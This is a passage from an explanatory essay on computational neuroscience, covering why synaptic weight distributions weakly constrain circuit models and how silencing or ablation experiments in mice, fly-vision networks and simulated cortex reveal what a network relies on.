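| Share of total strength in the strongest 20% of weights | 44% | 56% |

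The shapes differ most in the upper tail, but a summary statistic can hide this difference. About 20% of cortical synapses account for 50% of total synaptic strength, according to *Network Self-Organization Explains the Statistics and Dynamics of Synaptic Connection Strengths in Cortex* (Zheng, Dimitrakakis and Triesch, 2013). That value lies midway between those in the two columns, so it would hardly help a modeller choose between them.

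### A neuron that stores as much as it can

Some theorists derive the histogram of synaptic weights from what a neuron has to learn. They use the perceptron, a model neuron that responds if the weighted sum of its inputs is high enough, and require it to respond to some input patterns and not to others. Each extra pattern rules out some settings of the weights, until almost none are left at maximum capacity.

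Near that limit, the weights of an unconstrained perceptron follow a normal distribution, as Zhong, Lee and colleagues (2022) explain in *A theory of learning with constrained weight-distribution*. If each weight has to keep a fixed sign, as Dale's principle requires, the theory predicts that many weights will be exactly zero and the rest will be half-normal. This is roughly because many excitatory synapses would be more useful with a negative weight, and zero is the closest value they can take.

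The prediction also holds approximately for some memory networks. In *A Three-Threshold Learning Rule Approaches the Maximal Capacity of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), the weight distribution of a recurrent network storing as many patterns as it could had a peak at zero and a truncated bell curve above zero. The more robust the network's memories were to disturbance, the more of its synapses were silent. *Optimal Properties of Analog Perceptrons with Excitatory Weights* (2013) derives the same distribution for neurons with graded outputs.

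If cortical weights had this shape, it would suggest that cortical neurons store nearly as much as they can, though it would not show what they store. But Zhong and colleagues point out that cortical measurements typically look log-normal. The predicted peak at zero is also hard to check, because a connection with zero strength produces no voltage change and so looks like no connection.

The amount of information a network stores doesn't determine its weight histogram either. *Energy Efficient Sparse Connectivity from Imbalanced Synaptic Plasticity Rules* (2015) compares two ways of finding weights that store the same amount of information. One gave a roughly exponential histogram. The other set about half the weights to zero and gave the rest a truncated bell curve. Two networks can therefore have different weight histograms and still perform the same function.

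Zhong and colleagues approached the question from the other direction. They took a weight distribution as given and calculated how many random patterns a perceptron could store with it. If the weights have a mean square of 1, the capacity is

patterns per weight = 2 × (1 − W²/2)²

W is the root mean square distance the weights would have to move to form a standard bell curve. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, shifted so that the mean square is still 1, has a W of 1. Weights with this distribution have a capacity of 0.5 patterns per weight, compared with 2 for the standard bell curve.

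Zhong and colleagues found that neurons with log-normal excitatory and inhibitory weights have the highest capacity when the spreads of those weights are close to the ones measured in cortex. The log-normal shape may therefore be useful to the brain. However, capacity here means the number of patterns a neuron can store, and a higher capacity could benefit a cortex whether it held its memories in loops or in sequences.

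### Log-normal weights without a task

Multiplicative growth is a simpler explanation. Suppose that each day a synapse's strength rises or falls by a factor of 1.1, at random. The logarithm of its strength then moves up or down by a fixed amount, and the sum of many such moves follows a bell curve, so the strengths follow a log-normal distribution. If all the synapses start with a strength of 1, about two thirds will have strengths between 0.4 and 2.6 after 100 days.

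Economists call this process Gibrat's law and first used it to explain company sizes. Zheng and colleagues note that it can't be the whole explanation, because the spread would increase forever. After 400 days in the example, the same two thirds would range from 0.15 to 6.7. Something must limit the strengths, such as a cap on the total strength of a neuron's inputs.

Real spines do not grow exactly multiplicatively either. *In Vivo Volume Dynamics of Dendritic Spines in the Neocortex of Wild-Type and Fmr1 KO Mice* (2018) reports that, in the visual cortex of living mice, fluctuations in spine volume are proportional to the volume to the power of 2/3. A spine with eight times the volume therefore fluctuates four times as much, whereas multiplicative growth would make it fluctuate eight times as much.

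Zheng and colleagues offer a more detailed mechanism. They simulated 200 excitatory and 40 inhibitory neurons with no task to learn. Synapses strengthened or weakened according to the order in which the two neurons fired, new synapses occasionally appeared, and each neuron kept its total excitatory input constant. Strong synapses were more likely to grow further, while the fixed total forced others to shrink. After 10,000 time steps the excitatory weights were approximately log-normal, whether they started out uniform, Gaussian, exponential or all identical. This distribution did not emerge when they removed the constraint on total input or stopped new synapses from forming.

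There is evidence of this shape even in tissue whose neurons can hardly communicate. In *Skewed distribution of spines is independent of presynaptic transmitter release and synaptic plasticity* (2023), Rößler, Jungenitz and colleagues analysed hippocampal slices from mice that lacked two proteins needed to release transmitter. Release was almost completely blocked, yet after one, two and three weeks in culture the spine sizes were about as close to log-normal as in normal slices. The researchers also stimulated one pathway in living rats for two hours. Spines grew in the stimulated layer and shrank in neighbouring layers, which changed the average size and the spread, but the distribution stayed roughly log-normal.

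These are hippocampal neurons, and the blocked ones were in culture, so the result may not apply in every detail to a working cortex. It is still strong evidence against reading the shape of the weight distribution as a sign of memory, because neurons that barely transmit signals to one another cannot be performing a working-memory task.

### The learning rule and the starting weights

A trained model's weight distribution depends partly on how the training procedure changes weights. Ordinary gradient descent adds the same amount to a weak synapse as to a strong one if their gradients are equal. For example, it might move weights of 0.1 and 1 to 0.15 and 1.05. A multiplicative rule, which can lower the same loss, would instead raise both by 5%, to 0.105 and 1.05.

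Pogodin, Cornford and colleagues (2023), in *Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity*, worked out what these rules do to the histogram. When training changes the weights only slightly and inputs are not too strongly correlated, the result is

f(final weight) = f(starting weight) + a draw from a bell curve

f(w) is the weight itself for ordinary gradient descent and the logarithm of the weight for the multiplicative rule. The last term follows a bell curve because it sums many small contributions from the training examples. The inputs can affect the curve's width, but its shape doesn't depend on the loss or the data. If every weight starts at 1, gradient descent therefore produces a bell curve around 1, and the multiplicative rule produces a log-normal distribution, whatever the task.

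Pogodin and colleagues tested this by training pretrained image-recognition networks further on new images. With each of three learning rules, the distribution of weight changes was close to a bell curve under the appropriate f. In most cases, the f that gave the closest fit to a bell curve was the one corresponding to the rule used in training.

The test requires the starting weights, which brain data rarely include. Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, measured spine sizes with an electron microscope and found two overlapping log-normal groups. Pogodin and colleagues could reproduce this size distribution with the multiplicative rule if the weights started at two fixed values, but also with an additive rule and different starting weights. They still concluded that the data rule out ordinary gradient descent.

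This dependence on starting weights seems to conflict with Zheng and colleagues' simulation, in which four different starting histograms led to the same shape. But Pogodin and colleagues' theorem covers small weight changes, whereas Zheng and colleagues' network had eliminated a substantial fraction of its original synapses. Training also changed the weights a great deal in the 2024 memory network, so the theorem may not apply to it. Retraining that network from differently shaped starting distributions would still test whether its inhibitory weights become log-normal each time.

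A match between a model's weight distribution and the measured synaptic one supports one circuit over others only if the others would have been less likely to produce it. Multiplicative growth, self-organization and several combinations of learning rule and starting weights can all produce log-normal weights, in networks with or without memory. Weight distributions are more useful for testing theories of how synapses change, as in Pogodin and colleagues' case against ordinary gradient descent.

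### Identical weights, with and without memory

Even if a log-normal histogram had only one cause, it would not identify a circuit, because networks with different wiring can have the same weights. Suppose neurons A, B and C each fire when their input reaches 1, every spike arrives one time step later, and the network has three connections, each with a weight of 1. In a ring, A connects to B, B to C, and C back to A. In a network without a loop, A connects to B and C, and B connects to C. The table shows which neurons fire after a single pulse at A.

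| Time step | Ring | No loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A |
| 1 | B | B and C |
| 2 | C | C |
| 3 | A | None |
| 4 | B | None |

The pulse circulates in the ring forever, so the ring's activity continues to show that it arrived. In the other network, the activity dies after two steps because C has no outgoing connections. Both networks have the same weight histogram, with three weights of 1, and the same connection density, with three of the six possible connections.

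Three connections can be placed among three neurons in 20 ways, all with the same histogram of weights. Fourteen of these arrangements contain a loop that can keep a pulse going, and the other six do not. Larger networks allow far more arrangements. The 2024 memory network has about 3,200 inhibitory weights. Rearranging them among their connections also leaves the histogram unchanged, and the number of ways to do so has about 9,800 digits.

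Laje and Buonomano (2012), in *Complexity without chaos*, performed such a rearrangement on a trained network. They started with 800 randomly connected non-spiking units. A 50-millisecond input set off a complicated pattern of activity, but the network was chaotic. Tiny differences between two trials grew exponentially at a rate of about 7 per second, or more than a thousandfold in one second, so the same input never produced the same pattern for long.

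They then trained the units to reproduce one of their own patterns for two seconds. After training, small differences no longer grew significantly during that period, and the network could recover from disturbances. Such a stable pattern can serve as a memory of when the input arrived, because the activity is different at each moment. With similar training, a network could produce a correctly timed response five seconds after a brief input.

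Training also changed the weight histogram, which began as a bell curve and ended with longer tails. When Laje and Buonomano shuffled the trained weights among the existing connections of one network, the histogram and the connection map stayed the same, but the activity became unstable again. The memory depended on which connections had which weights, so a complete map of which neurons connect and a perfect match in the weight distribution would not have been enough to reproduce it.

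The trained networks' weight distributions also had long tails, and pairs of units connected in both directions had stronger connections than pairs connected in one. Song and colleagues had found both features in rat visual cortex. But Laje and Buonomano describe their learning procedure as biologically unrealistic, and each unit could both excite and inhibit others, which violates Dale's principle. A network can therefore have these features without the cortex's constraints or way of learning.

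### A visual cortex with and without measured weights

Weight data may be more useful as a constraint on training than as a comparison afterwards. Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, tested this with a model of mouse primary visual cortex that has about 67,000 spiking neurons of 19 cell types and roughly 24 million connections. Electron microscopy data gave the probability that one cell type connects to another at a given distance, and the modellers used these probabilities to draw individual connections at random. The resulting map is much more detailed than one based on a single connection probability, but it does not copy the connections of any particular mouse.

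The starting weights were based on recordings of connected neurons and followed a log-normal distribution for each type of connection. Ito and colleagues trained the networks to match neural activity, not to do a memory task. The networks received a grey screen or moving stripes as input for half a second at a time. Training brought their firing rates, their synchrony and their selectivity for the stripes' orientation and direction closer to recordings of 3,156 neurons from 48 mice. Training could change the strength of a connection but not its sign, and it could not add or remove connections.

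One term in the loss kept the weight distributions close to the measured ones. For each pair of cell types, it sorted the weights by size and compared them with the sorted starting weights:

penalty = average of |q-th smallest weight now − q-th smallest weight at the start|

If three synapses start with weights of 1, 2 and 6 and end with weights of 6, 1 and 2, the penalty is zero. Training could therefore rearrange the weights within each connection type, as long as their histogram stayed nearly the same.

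Ito and colleagues scored each network by comparing its histogram of a property, such as firing rate, with the histogram from the mice. The score is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative histograms, so 1 is a perfect match. Training raised the median score from 0.21 to 0.70 for firing rates in response to each neuron's preferred direction, and from 0.56 to 0.64 for orientation selectivity. The trained networks also responded more realistically to natural photographs, which they had not seen in training, scoring 0.65 for firing rates compared with 0.24 for untrained networks.

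Ito and colleagues then trained ten networks without the weight penalty. These also started with one weight value for all excitatory connections and another for all inhibitory ones.

| | With measured weight distributions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Firing-rate score | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Orientation-selectivity score | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Excitatory connections within layer 2/3 | Stronger between neurons that prefer the same direction | Weaker between neurons that prefer the same orientation |
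| Connections in general | Excitation tends to be stronger between neurons that respond alike, inhibition between neurons that respond oppositely | Strong connections both between neurons that respond alike and between those that respond oppositely |

The networks without the constraint matched the activity at least as well, but their wiring followed different rules, so activity alone could not have shown which rules were right. This degeneracy occurred in a model with 19 cell types and detailed biological data. However, the scores compare only histograms of activity, and a stricter comparison, neuron by neuron or moment by moment, might have separated the two groups of networks.

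Ito and colleagues conclude that measurements of synapses act as "selectors among functionally equivalent solutions". That is a reasonable reading, but the experiment changed both the penalty and the starting weights, and either could have caused the new wiring rules. Pogodin and colleagues' work gives a reason to suspect the starting weights. Training from the measured weights without the penalty would help separate the two effects. Another useful control would be to impose a wrong distribution, such as a half-normal. If it led to the same wiring rules as the measured one, the rules would depend on having some limit on the weights rather than on the brain's own distribution.

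The constrained networks have some anatomical support. Ito and colleagues compared them with an electron-microscopy dataset with known preferred directions for many excitatory neurons. Across all these neurons, pairs with similar preferences tended to have larger synapses between them, as in the model. Only some pathways had enough data to test the model's predictions, and the predictions held in those. However, Ito and colleagues report this comparison only for the constrained networks, so it doesn't show that the constraint improved the agreement with anatomy.

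### Which neurons have the strong synapses

The same model also shows why the placement of strong synapses matters. Ito and colleagues divided the neurons of each type in the centre of the model into three equal groups by total outgoing weight. Among excitatory neurons, the groups had similar firing rates and selectivity. Among inhibitory neurons, the groups differed clearly after training, but much less or not at all before it.

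The modellers then silenced some of these groups with a strong inhibitory current. Each inhibitory group made up only about 1% of all the neurons in the model, but silencing one affected the whole network:

- Without the inhibitory neurons with the highest outgoing weights, firing rose across the network and neurons became less selective for orientation.
- Without those with the lowest outgoing weights, excitatory neurons in layers 2/3 and 4 fired less, although the network had lost inhibition.

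The effects probably differ because the two groups have different targets. High-weight neurons mainly inhibit excitatory neurons, while low-weight neurons mainly inhibit other inhibitory neurons. Silencing the low-weight neurons therefore releases those other inhibitory neurons to suppress the excitatory cells. The effects also depended on the type of inhibitory neuron. They were strongest for PV neurons, varied by layer for SST neurons, and were weaker for VIP neurons.

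A weight histogram would look the same whether the strong synapses of a cell type all came from a third of its neurons or were spread evenly across them. It also doesn't show that the high-weight neurons mostly target excitatory cells. The simulations predict that mice have such groups in their visual cortex. Experimenters would need to test this, though Ito and colleagues note that the simulations agree with recent findings in the piriform cortex, which processes smell.

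### How far a weight constraint helps

If a modeller builds measured weights into training, finding them in the trained model is not evidence for premise 3, because the agreement is guaranteed or nearly guaranteed. The constraint instead strengthens premise 1, that the model shares the brain's constraints. This is a sensible trade, because a histogram match found after training is weak evidence, while a constraint during training can rule out some circuits that fit the activity.

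Zhong and colleagues provide support from a case where the right answer is known. They trained one perceptron, the student, on examples labelled by another, the teacher. The student learned the teacher's rule better when it was also given the distribution of the teacher's weights than when it had no constraint or was given only the signs of the weights. Together with the examples, the distribution narrowed the search, although it didn't reveal the teacher's individual weights. But a perceptron has no loops, so the result doesn't show that a weight distribution would help identify a recurrent memory circuit.

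A weight distribution can rule out more when the measurements divide the connections more finely. In the three-neuron example, one histogram for the whole network cannot distinguish the ring from the network without a loop. If A, B and C belonged to different cell types and each pair of types had its own histogram, the histograms would differ, because only the ring has a connection from C to A. With one neuron per type, a full set of histograms would be a complete wiring diagram with weights. The 2024 memory network had only two histograms, one for excitatory and one for inhibitory connections, while Ito and colleagues had one for each pair of their 19 types. But each of their types includes many neurons, and the weights could still be arranged in almost any way among the neurons within a type.

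Ito and colleagues' networks did not need memory, so their experiment does not show whether measured weights would favour one memory mechanism over another. A direct test would be to train networks on a working-memory task from the same starting weights, with and without the measured distributions as a constraint, and check whether the constraint changes how they hold the cue through the delay.

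## How interventions show that a network relies on a circuit

Most of the comparisons so far were between undisturbed networks and undisturbed brains. They can show that a group of neurons carries information about a cue, but not whether behaviour relies on those neurons. For example, a neuron might fire for "left" throughout the delay only because it receives a copy of a memory held elsewhere. To find out, an experimenter has to change the neuron's activity and see whether the behaviour changes too.

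*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) describes two circuits that look the same until someone intervenes. Each has two brain areas, A and B, which are either both active or both silent on any trial. In the first circuit, an outside signal activates A, which activates B. In the second, each area receives its own outside signal and activates the other.

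Suppose the signal in the first circuit arrives on 36% of trials, and each signal in the second arrives independently on 20%. At least one of the second circuit's signals then arrives on 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of trials, so both areas are active equally often in the two circuits. An experimenter who records only whether the areas are active can't tell the circuits apart, however many trials they record. But if the experimenter silences B, A stays active on 36% of trials in the first circuit and on only 20% in the second, because B no longer activates it there.

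### Necessity, sufficiency and the size of an effect

A component is necessary for a capability, under a stated intervention, if removing it makes the network lose the capability. A set of components is sufficient if the network keeps the capability when the experimenter removes everything else.

Neuroscientists usually test whether neurons are sufficient for a behaviour by activating them and checking whether the behaviour follows, because they can't remove the rest of an animal's brain. Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019) tested both necessity and sufficiency in mice that had learned to lick in response to a visual stimulus. They used optogenetics, which makes neurons sensitive to light so that experimenters can switch them on or off. Disrupting the neurons that responded to the stimulus made the mice worse at the task. Activating just two neurons with no stimulus present triggered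 licking.

Those two neurons could set off the rest of the group, so they were sufficient to start the behaviour in an intact brain. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the behaviour would survive without the other neurons.

Necessity is all or nothing, but reliance comes in degrees. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, measures the effect of removing component j as

effect = (M_clean − M_without j) / M_clean

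where M is some measure of the network's output and M_clean is its value in the intact network. If the output is 10 and falls to 4 without the component, the effect is 0.6. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, 1 means that the output disappeared, and a value above 1 means that it reversed. Removing a component that was holding the network back gives a negative effect. The ratio becomes unreliable when the clean output is close to zero, because a tiny change then looks like a large effect.

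An experimenter who removes a component has to replace its output with some value, even if that value is zero. Suppose a neuron fires 12 times per second after a left light and 8 times after a right light, and the network answers "left" if the rate is above 10. Let M be the rate minus 10, so M is 2 on a normal left trial. The table shows what happens on that trial when the experimenter replaces the neuron's firing rate.

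| Replacement value | New output | Effect | The question this answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 6 | Does the network need the neuron to fire at all? |
| 10, the average over all trials | 0 | 1 | Does it need the neuron's information about the cue? |
| 8, from a right trial | −2 | 2 | Can the neuron's signal change the answer? |
| 12, from another left trial | 2 | 0 | Does it need anything that differs between one left trial and another? |

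The same neuron has four different effects, and all four are correct. The neuron's rate is never zero during the task, so some of the largest effect could come from putting the network in an unfamiliar state. Yavuz found the same contrast between the first and last rows for 12 neurons in a language model.

A backup pathway can hide a network's reliance on another pathway altogether. Suppose pathway P carries a signal of 10 to the output and also inhibits pathway Q, which could carry nearly the same signal but is normally silent.

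| Intervention | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove P | 9, because Q takes over | 0.1 |
| Remove Q | 10 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | 1 |
| Remove P and hold Q at its normal value of zero | 0 | 1 |

The intact network uses only P, yet removing P has an effect of just 0.1. Testing one pathway at a time would therefore suggest that the network hardly needs either. Removing both shows that it needs at least one of them, and removing P while holding Q at its normal value shows that it normally uses P. This last test is easy to run in a model but very hard to run in an animal.

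### Silencing half of a mouse's memory

The mouse brain has a backup of this kind for working memory. In Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, mice felt the position of a pole with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds, and licked left or right to report it. The task depends on the anterior lateral motor cortex, an area at the front of the brain with one half in each hemisphere. During the delay, neurons in both halves signalled the coming choice, and it was almost always the same choice in both.

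Briefly silencing one half lowered the share of correct choices only from 83.9% to 77.3%. The effect formula gives 0.08 for this change, but a mouse that guesses is right half the time. Counting only performance above 50%, the effect is 0.19. Silencing had a similar effect on the neurons. By the end of the delay, the difference in firing between left and right trials was 2.24 spikes per second, 22% less than the 2.87 on undisturbed trials.

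When Chen and colleagues silenced both halves of the area early in the delay, the difference in firing between left and right trials disappeared in both. Silencing only one half can hide the area's contribution to the memory, because either half can make up for the loss of the other.

The mice also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In some, each half kept its signal while the other was silent. In others, silencing the left half eliminated the signal in the right half, while silencing the right half hardly affected the left. Mice whose undisturbed half kept its signal recovered best, both in their neural activity and in their choices.

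Training seems to shape this arrangement. The pole was on the mouse's right, and touch on that side of the body goes mainly to the left hemisphere, which may be why the left half drove the right. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right half drove the left. So the hemisphere that the memory relies on may differ between mice that do the task equally well.

Optogenetic disturbances can also help distinguish memory mechanisms. In earlier experiments on this brain area, activity during the delay moved towards one of two end points, which corresponded to the two lick directions. After a brief disturbance, it usually returned to the same end point, but occasionally it moved to the other and the mouse licked the wrong way. A line attractor, which can hold any value along a continuous range, would have left the activity wherever the disturbance put it. The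 recovery is therefore evidence for a network with separate stable states, like the steady-firing mechanism for left and right lights. It doesn't identify the connections that create those states.

Kayvon Daie, Karel Svoboda and Shaul Druckmann looked for such connections in the motor cortex by stimulating eight neurons at a time in a circuit of about 100,000, according to Medical Xpress' *Neuroscientists identify brain circuit motifs that support short-term memory* (2021). Daie explained that a single neuron retains its input for only about 10 milliseconds, but two connected neurons could keep passing it back and forth.

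The results fit this idea. Stimulating one group changed the activity of some neighbours, mostly ones that preferred the same lick direction, and the changes lasted for seconds after the light went off. Different groups affected different neighbours, which suggests that the area contains many small loops that can each hold a memory. Stimulating just eight neurons could bias which way the mouse later licked.

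However, Daie told Medical Xpress that activating neurons that seemed to belong to one memory could drive the opposite action. The researchers could predict when this would happen only by looking at how the stimulation had changed the wider network. The behaviour depends on all of those changes, so reliably affecting the choice by stimulating a particular eight neurons is not enough to show that those neurons store "left".

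### Predicting an intervention the model has not seen

Interventions can also test a model of a brain. The modeller fits the model to undisturbed activity, silences some of its neurons, and checks whether the result matches what happens when an experimenter silences the corresponding neurons in the animal. Because the fit used no data from disturbed trials, a good prediction is evidence that the model has captured some of the causes of the brain's activity as well as the activity itself.

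Sourmpis and colleagues first ran this test on two simulated brains whose wiring they knew. Each had two areas of 250 spiking neurons. In the feedforward brain, signals went only from area A to area B, while in the recurrent brain they went both ways. The researchers had trained both brains to produce almost identical activity when undisturbed.

They then fitted two kinds of model to recordings of all 500 neurons. The standard model had smooth firing rates, and any neuron could excite or inhibit any other. The biological model used spikes, followed Dale's principle, allowed inhibition only within an area, and was biased towards sparse connections between areas. Neither model was given information about whether the real wiring ran both ways.

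The table gives the distance between each model's activity in area A and the activity it was meant to reproduce, so lower is better. "With light" means the experimenters optogenetically activated or silenced area B. Each of the last four rows is for the biological model with one feature removed.

| Model | Feedforward, undisturbed | Feedforward, with light | Recurrent, undisturbed | Recurrent, with light |
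|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Biological | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| No Dale's principle | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| Inhibition between areas allowed | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| No spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| No preference for sparse connections | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The standard model matched undisturbed activity slightly better than the biological model, but it was much less accurate when the light was on. Its predictions of how often area A would respond were then off by 48.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the biological model. In this case, a modeller who chose between the two by how well they matched undisturbed activity would have picked the wrong one.

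Dale's principle and local inhibition accounted for most of the improvement. The light acts on a particular type of cell, so a model must get that cell's direct effects right before it can predict anything further. If the model's inhibitory neurons in B wrongly connect to A, activating them inhibits A directly, which cannot happen in the simulated brains. Spikes made no significant difference overall, and the preference for sparse connections helped only with the feedforward brain. Some of these distances vary a lot between repeated fits, so the smaller differences in the table may not be meaningful.

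A harder test used recordings from real mice, which had to lick after a sound if they had felt a touch on a whisker one second earlier, and so had to remember the touch. Sourmpis and colleagues fitted models of 1,500 neurons in six brain areas to these recordings, then used them to predict how silencing each area at different stages of a trial would change how often the mice licked. The average error was 16 percentage points for the biological model and 21 for the standard one. The standard model again fit undisturbed activity better.

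This is a modest improvement. The biological model predicted the effects well for three areas and underestimated them for the other three. The experimenters recorded only the mice's behaviour during these disturbances, so nobody could check whether the model's neurons responded as the real ones did.

Premise 1 is that the model shares the brain's constraints, and a shared constraint is useful if it affects how the network responds to the intervention in question. The 2024 memory network obeys Dale's principle, which helped here, and uses spikes, which mattered much less. Sourmpis and colleagues suspect that spikes would matter more for precisely timed disturbances. Wang and colleagues did not report disturbing their network, so nobody knows what it would predict about silencing a mouse's parietal cortex.

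A model that passes this test could also help experimenters decide what to stimulate. For a small change Δu in the input to each of several neurons, the change in a behaviour Y is approximately

ΔY ≈ sum of (dY/du × Δu)

where dY/du is a gradient, the same kind of quantity that training uses to adjust weights. Sourmpis and colleagues used these gradients to pick 20 neurons at a time in a model of the mouse brain. Stimulating neurons with strongly positive gradients increased the simulated jaw movement, and stimulating those with negative gradients reduced it. They have not tried this in a living mouse.

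Interventions can also test a simplified description of a network. In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) fit the activity of a large network with a "latent circuit" of a few units, which represent variables such as the context and the sensory evidence. They applied the method to networks trained to attend to different kinds of evidence depending on context. The latent circuit indicated that the units representing the context inhibit responses to the irrelevant evidence.

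The latent circuit could have been just a convenient summary of the large network's activity. Langdon and Engel therefore used it to predict how particular patterns of change in the large network's connections would affect its behaviour, and the predictions were correct. This is stronger evidence than a good fit because it tests the proposed interaction itself. But they changed connections in trained networks, so the results establish a mechanism in those networks and don't show whether a brain uses the same one.

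### Checking circuit-finding methods against 604 removals

An experimenter can remove every component of a trained network in turn. Dhawan did this with flyvis, the model of the fly's visual system whose 50 trained versions share one connectome. These networks detect motion and do not spike, so the results are not direct evidence about working memory. The results are still useful here because flyvis is small enough for researchers to test methods developed for finding circuits in AI models.

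The components were the 604 connection classes, each made up of all the connections from one cell type to another. In ten of the networks, Dhawan removed each class separately and measured the effect on the motion the network signaled in response to a moving striped pattern, and on the backward motion it signaled when the stripes also swapped light and dark at every step.

#### Estimating an effect without removing anything

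Removing each component in turn is too slow in a large AI model, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. One such method, edge attribution patching, calculates how steeply the output depends on the signal a connection carries and multiplies this slope by how much removing the connection would change that signal.

The estimate of a connection's effect depends on the value that replaces its current. Suppose the output changes by 0.5 for each unit of current. Connection X carries a current of 10 and averages 9 on other inputs, while connection Y carries 3 and averages 0. Replacing the currents with zero changes the output by 5 for X and 1.5 for Y, so X appears more important. Replacing them with their averages changes the output by 0.5 for X and 1.5 for Y, so Y appears more important.

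| | Estimated change if set to zero | Estimated change if set to its average |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 0.5 |
| Y | 1.5 | 1.5 |

X is more important than Y if the experimenter sets connections to zero, but less important if they replace the connections with their averages. An estimate for one intervention can therefore be badly wrong for the other.

Dhawan measured how large this problem is. He found the true effects by replacing each connection class's current with its average over other movies, in which the stripes moved in different directions. Edge attribution patching estimates calculated for this replacement had an average rank correlation of 0.872 with the 604 true effects (1 would mean identical order). When Dhawan instead used the estimates for setting connections to zero, the correlation was 0.126, even though those estimates had correlations of about 0.9 with the true effects of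 setting connections to zero.

The mismatch interfered much less with finding the most important connections. Both versions ranked the 20 most important well above most of the others, though even the matched version placed only about 13 of them in its own top 20. A mismatched estimate may therefore be good enough for making a shortlist, but not for judging how much the network relies on each connection.

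#### Small circuits that contained the answer

Dhawan also looked for sufficient circuits by keeping a few connection classes and removing the rest, then testing the reduced network on eight clips of moving stripes. The network passed a clip if its output indicated nearly the same direction as the full network's, at between half and twice the strength, and its activity did not grow out of control. A circuit counted as sufficient if it passed at least six.

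With the removed connections set to zero, a step-by-step search found no sufficient circuit of up to 60 classes in any of the ten networks. Keeping the classes with the largest individual effects worked only when many were kept, typically 320 of the 604. One possible reason is that a signal needs an unbroken path through the network, and the individually important connections may not form one.

When Dhawan instead replaced each removed connection's current with its average during the same clip, the search found small circuits in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connection classes. But 13 of those 16 circuits passed the test without containing any path from the light receptors to the output.

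They could pass because the replacement currents contained information about the answer. A connection might have an average current of 6 when the stripes move right and 4 when they move left. Putting in 6 for a clip with rightward motion gives the rest of the network the direction of motion. With hundreds of such currents in place, the few remaining connections have very little left to compute. Averages from other movies leave out most of this information, so Dhawan used them as the main measure of true effects.

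The pass mark can mislead in a similar way. In another test, Dhawan counted a circuit as successful if it kept more than 80% of the full network's output, with no upper limit. Sets of two to eight connection classes passed. The output of these reduced networks was sometimes over a thousand times too large, and the sets passed at most two of the eight clips.

#### One intervention, fifty networks

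Dhawan silenced the output of all eight subtypes of T4 and T5, the fly's motion detectors, in each of the 50 trained networks and gave the networks the same eight clips.

| Clips still passed, out of 8 | Networks |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 40 |
| 3 or 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 |

Without T4 and T5, their main motion detectors, most of the networks lost the behaviour, but two still met the standard for a sufficient circuit. All 50 networks have the same connectome and learned the same task, so knowing the connectome and the task is not enough to establish that a given network relies on T4 and T5. As with the two hemispheres of the mouse brain, an experimenter who tested only one network could have reached the wrong conclusion about the others.

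Dhawan does not describe even the 40 failures as evidence that T4 and T5 are biologically necessary. The model's decoder, which turns activity into a motion estimate, takes input from 34 cell types, and silencing T4 and T5 removes eight of them. Some networks may have failed because the decoder received unfamiliar input, even if other cells still carried enough information about motion.

Dhawan took the decoder out of the test by measuring the direction preferences of the T4 and T5 cells directly. When only the motion pathway known from anatomy was active, at least six of the eight subtypes kept their preferences in just 4 of the 50 networks. A search that could add up to 15 cell types to a basic set found a set that met this criterion in 25 networks. All 25 sets included the cell type Mi1, but the rest of the set varied from network to network.

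The circuits Dhawan identified also depended on how strict the test was. In six networks that Dhawan examined more closely, most of the connections that came with the added cell types were unnecessary, and 13 to 31 of the added connection classes were enough. When Dhawan also required the strength of the cells' responses to stay within a factor of two of the original, only two of the six sets of cell types still passed.

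### The microprocessor objection

Dhawan warns against treating the effect of a lesion as a complete explanation of a mechanism, and cites Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who made this point with a machine that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the chip from an early games console, removed one transistor at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Some transistors were essential for one game but made no difference to the other two.

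The lesion results are accurate, but the chip has no circuit for that particular game. Each transistor does a small part of a general operation, such as adding two binary digits, and one game happens to need that operation at a moment when the others do not. A neuroscientist who found neurons like this might wrongly conclude that they belong to a circuit for that game.

The objection does not refute claims about reliance. The game does rely on the transistor, in the sense that it will not start without it, and this may be all that someone repairing the chip needs to know. The mistake is to conclude that the transistor's function is to run the game. Studies can avoid this mistake by testing a component on many tasks, since a part of an adder should matter whenever the chip has to add.

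Interventions can also test a hypothesis about what a component does, which is more ambitious than removing it to see whether something goes wrong. If a group of transistors adds two digits, changing one of its inputs from 0 to 1 should change the sum in a predictable way, in any program that uses it. Calling the group a "game circuit" doesn't allow such a prediction. Langdon and Engel did this kind of test, predicting what particular changes to the connections would do.

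Brains also tolerate damage better than chips do, which affects how much the example proves. Removing a single transistor can stop a chip from working, whereas mice kept most of their memory performance after losing the use of half of an important brain area for part of a trial. Lesions in a brain are therefore less likely to produce the dramatic, misleading results that Jonas and Kording found, but more likely to miss a component that the brain normally uses, because another can take over.

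Predicting the results of new interventions does not fully answer the objection either. A perfect copy of the chip would predict the effect of every possible lesion, but someone with only the copy would still not know that the chip contains an adder. Sourmpis and colleagues' test can show that one model captures the causal relationships in a brain better than another, but a model that passes may be as hard to understand as the brain.

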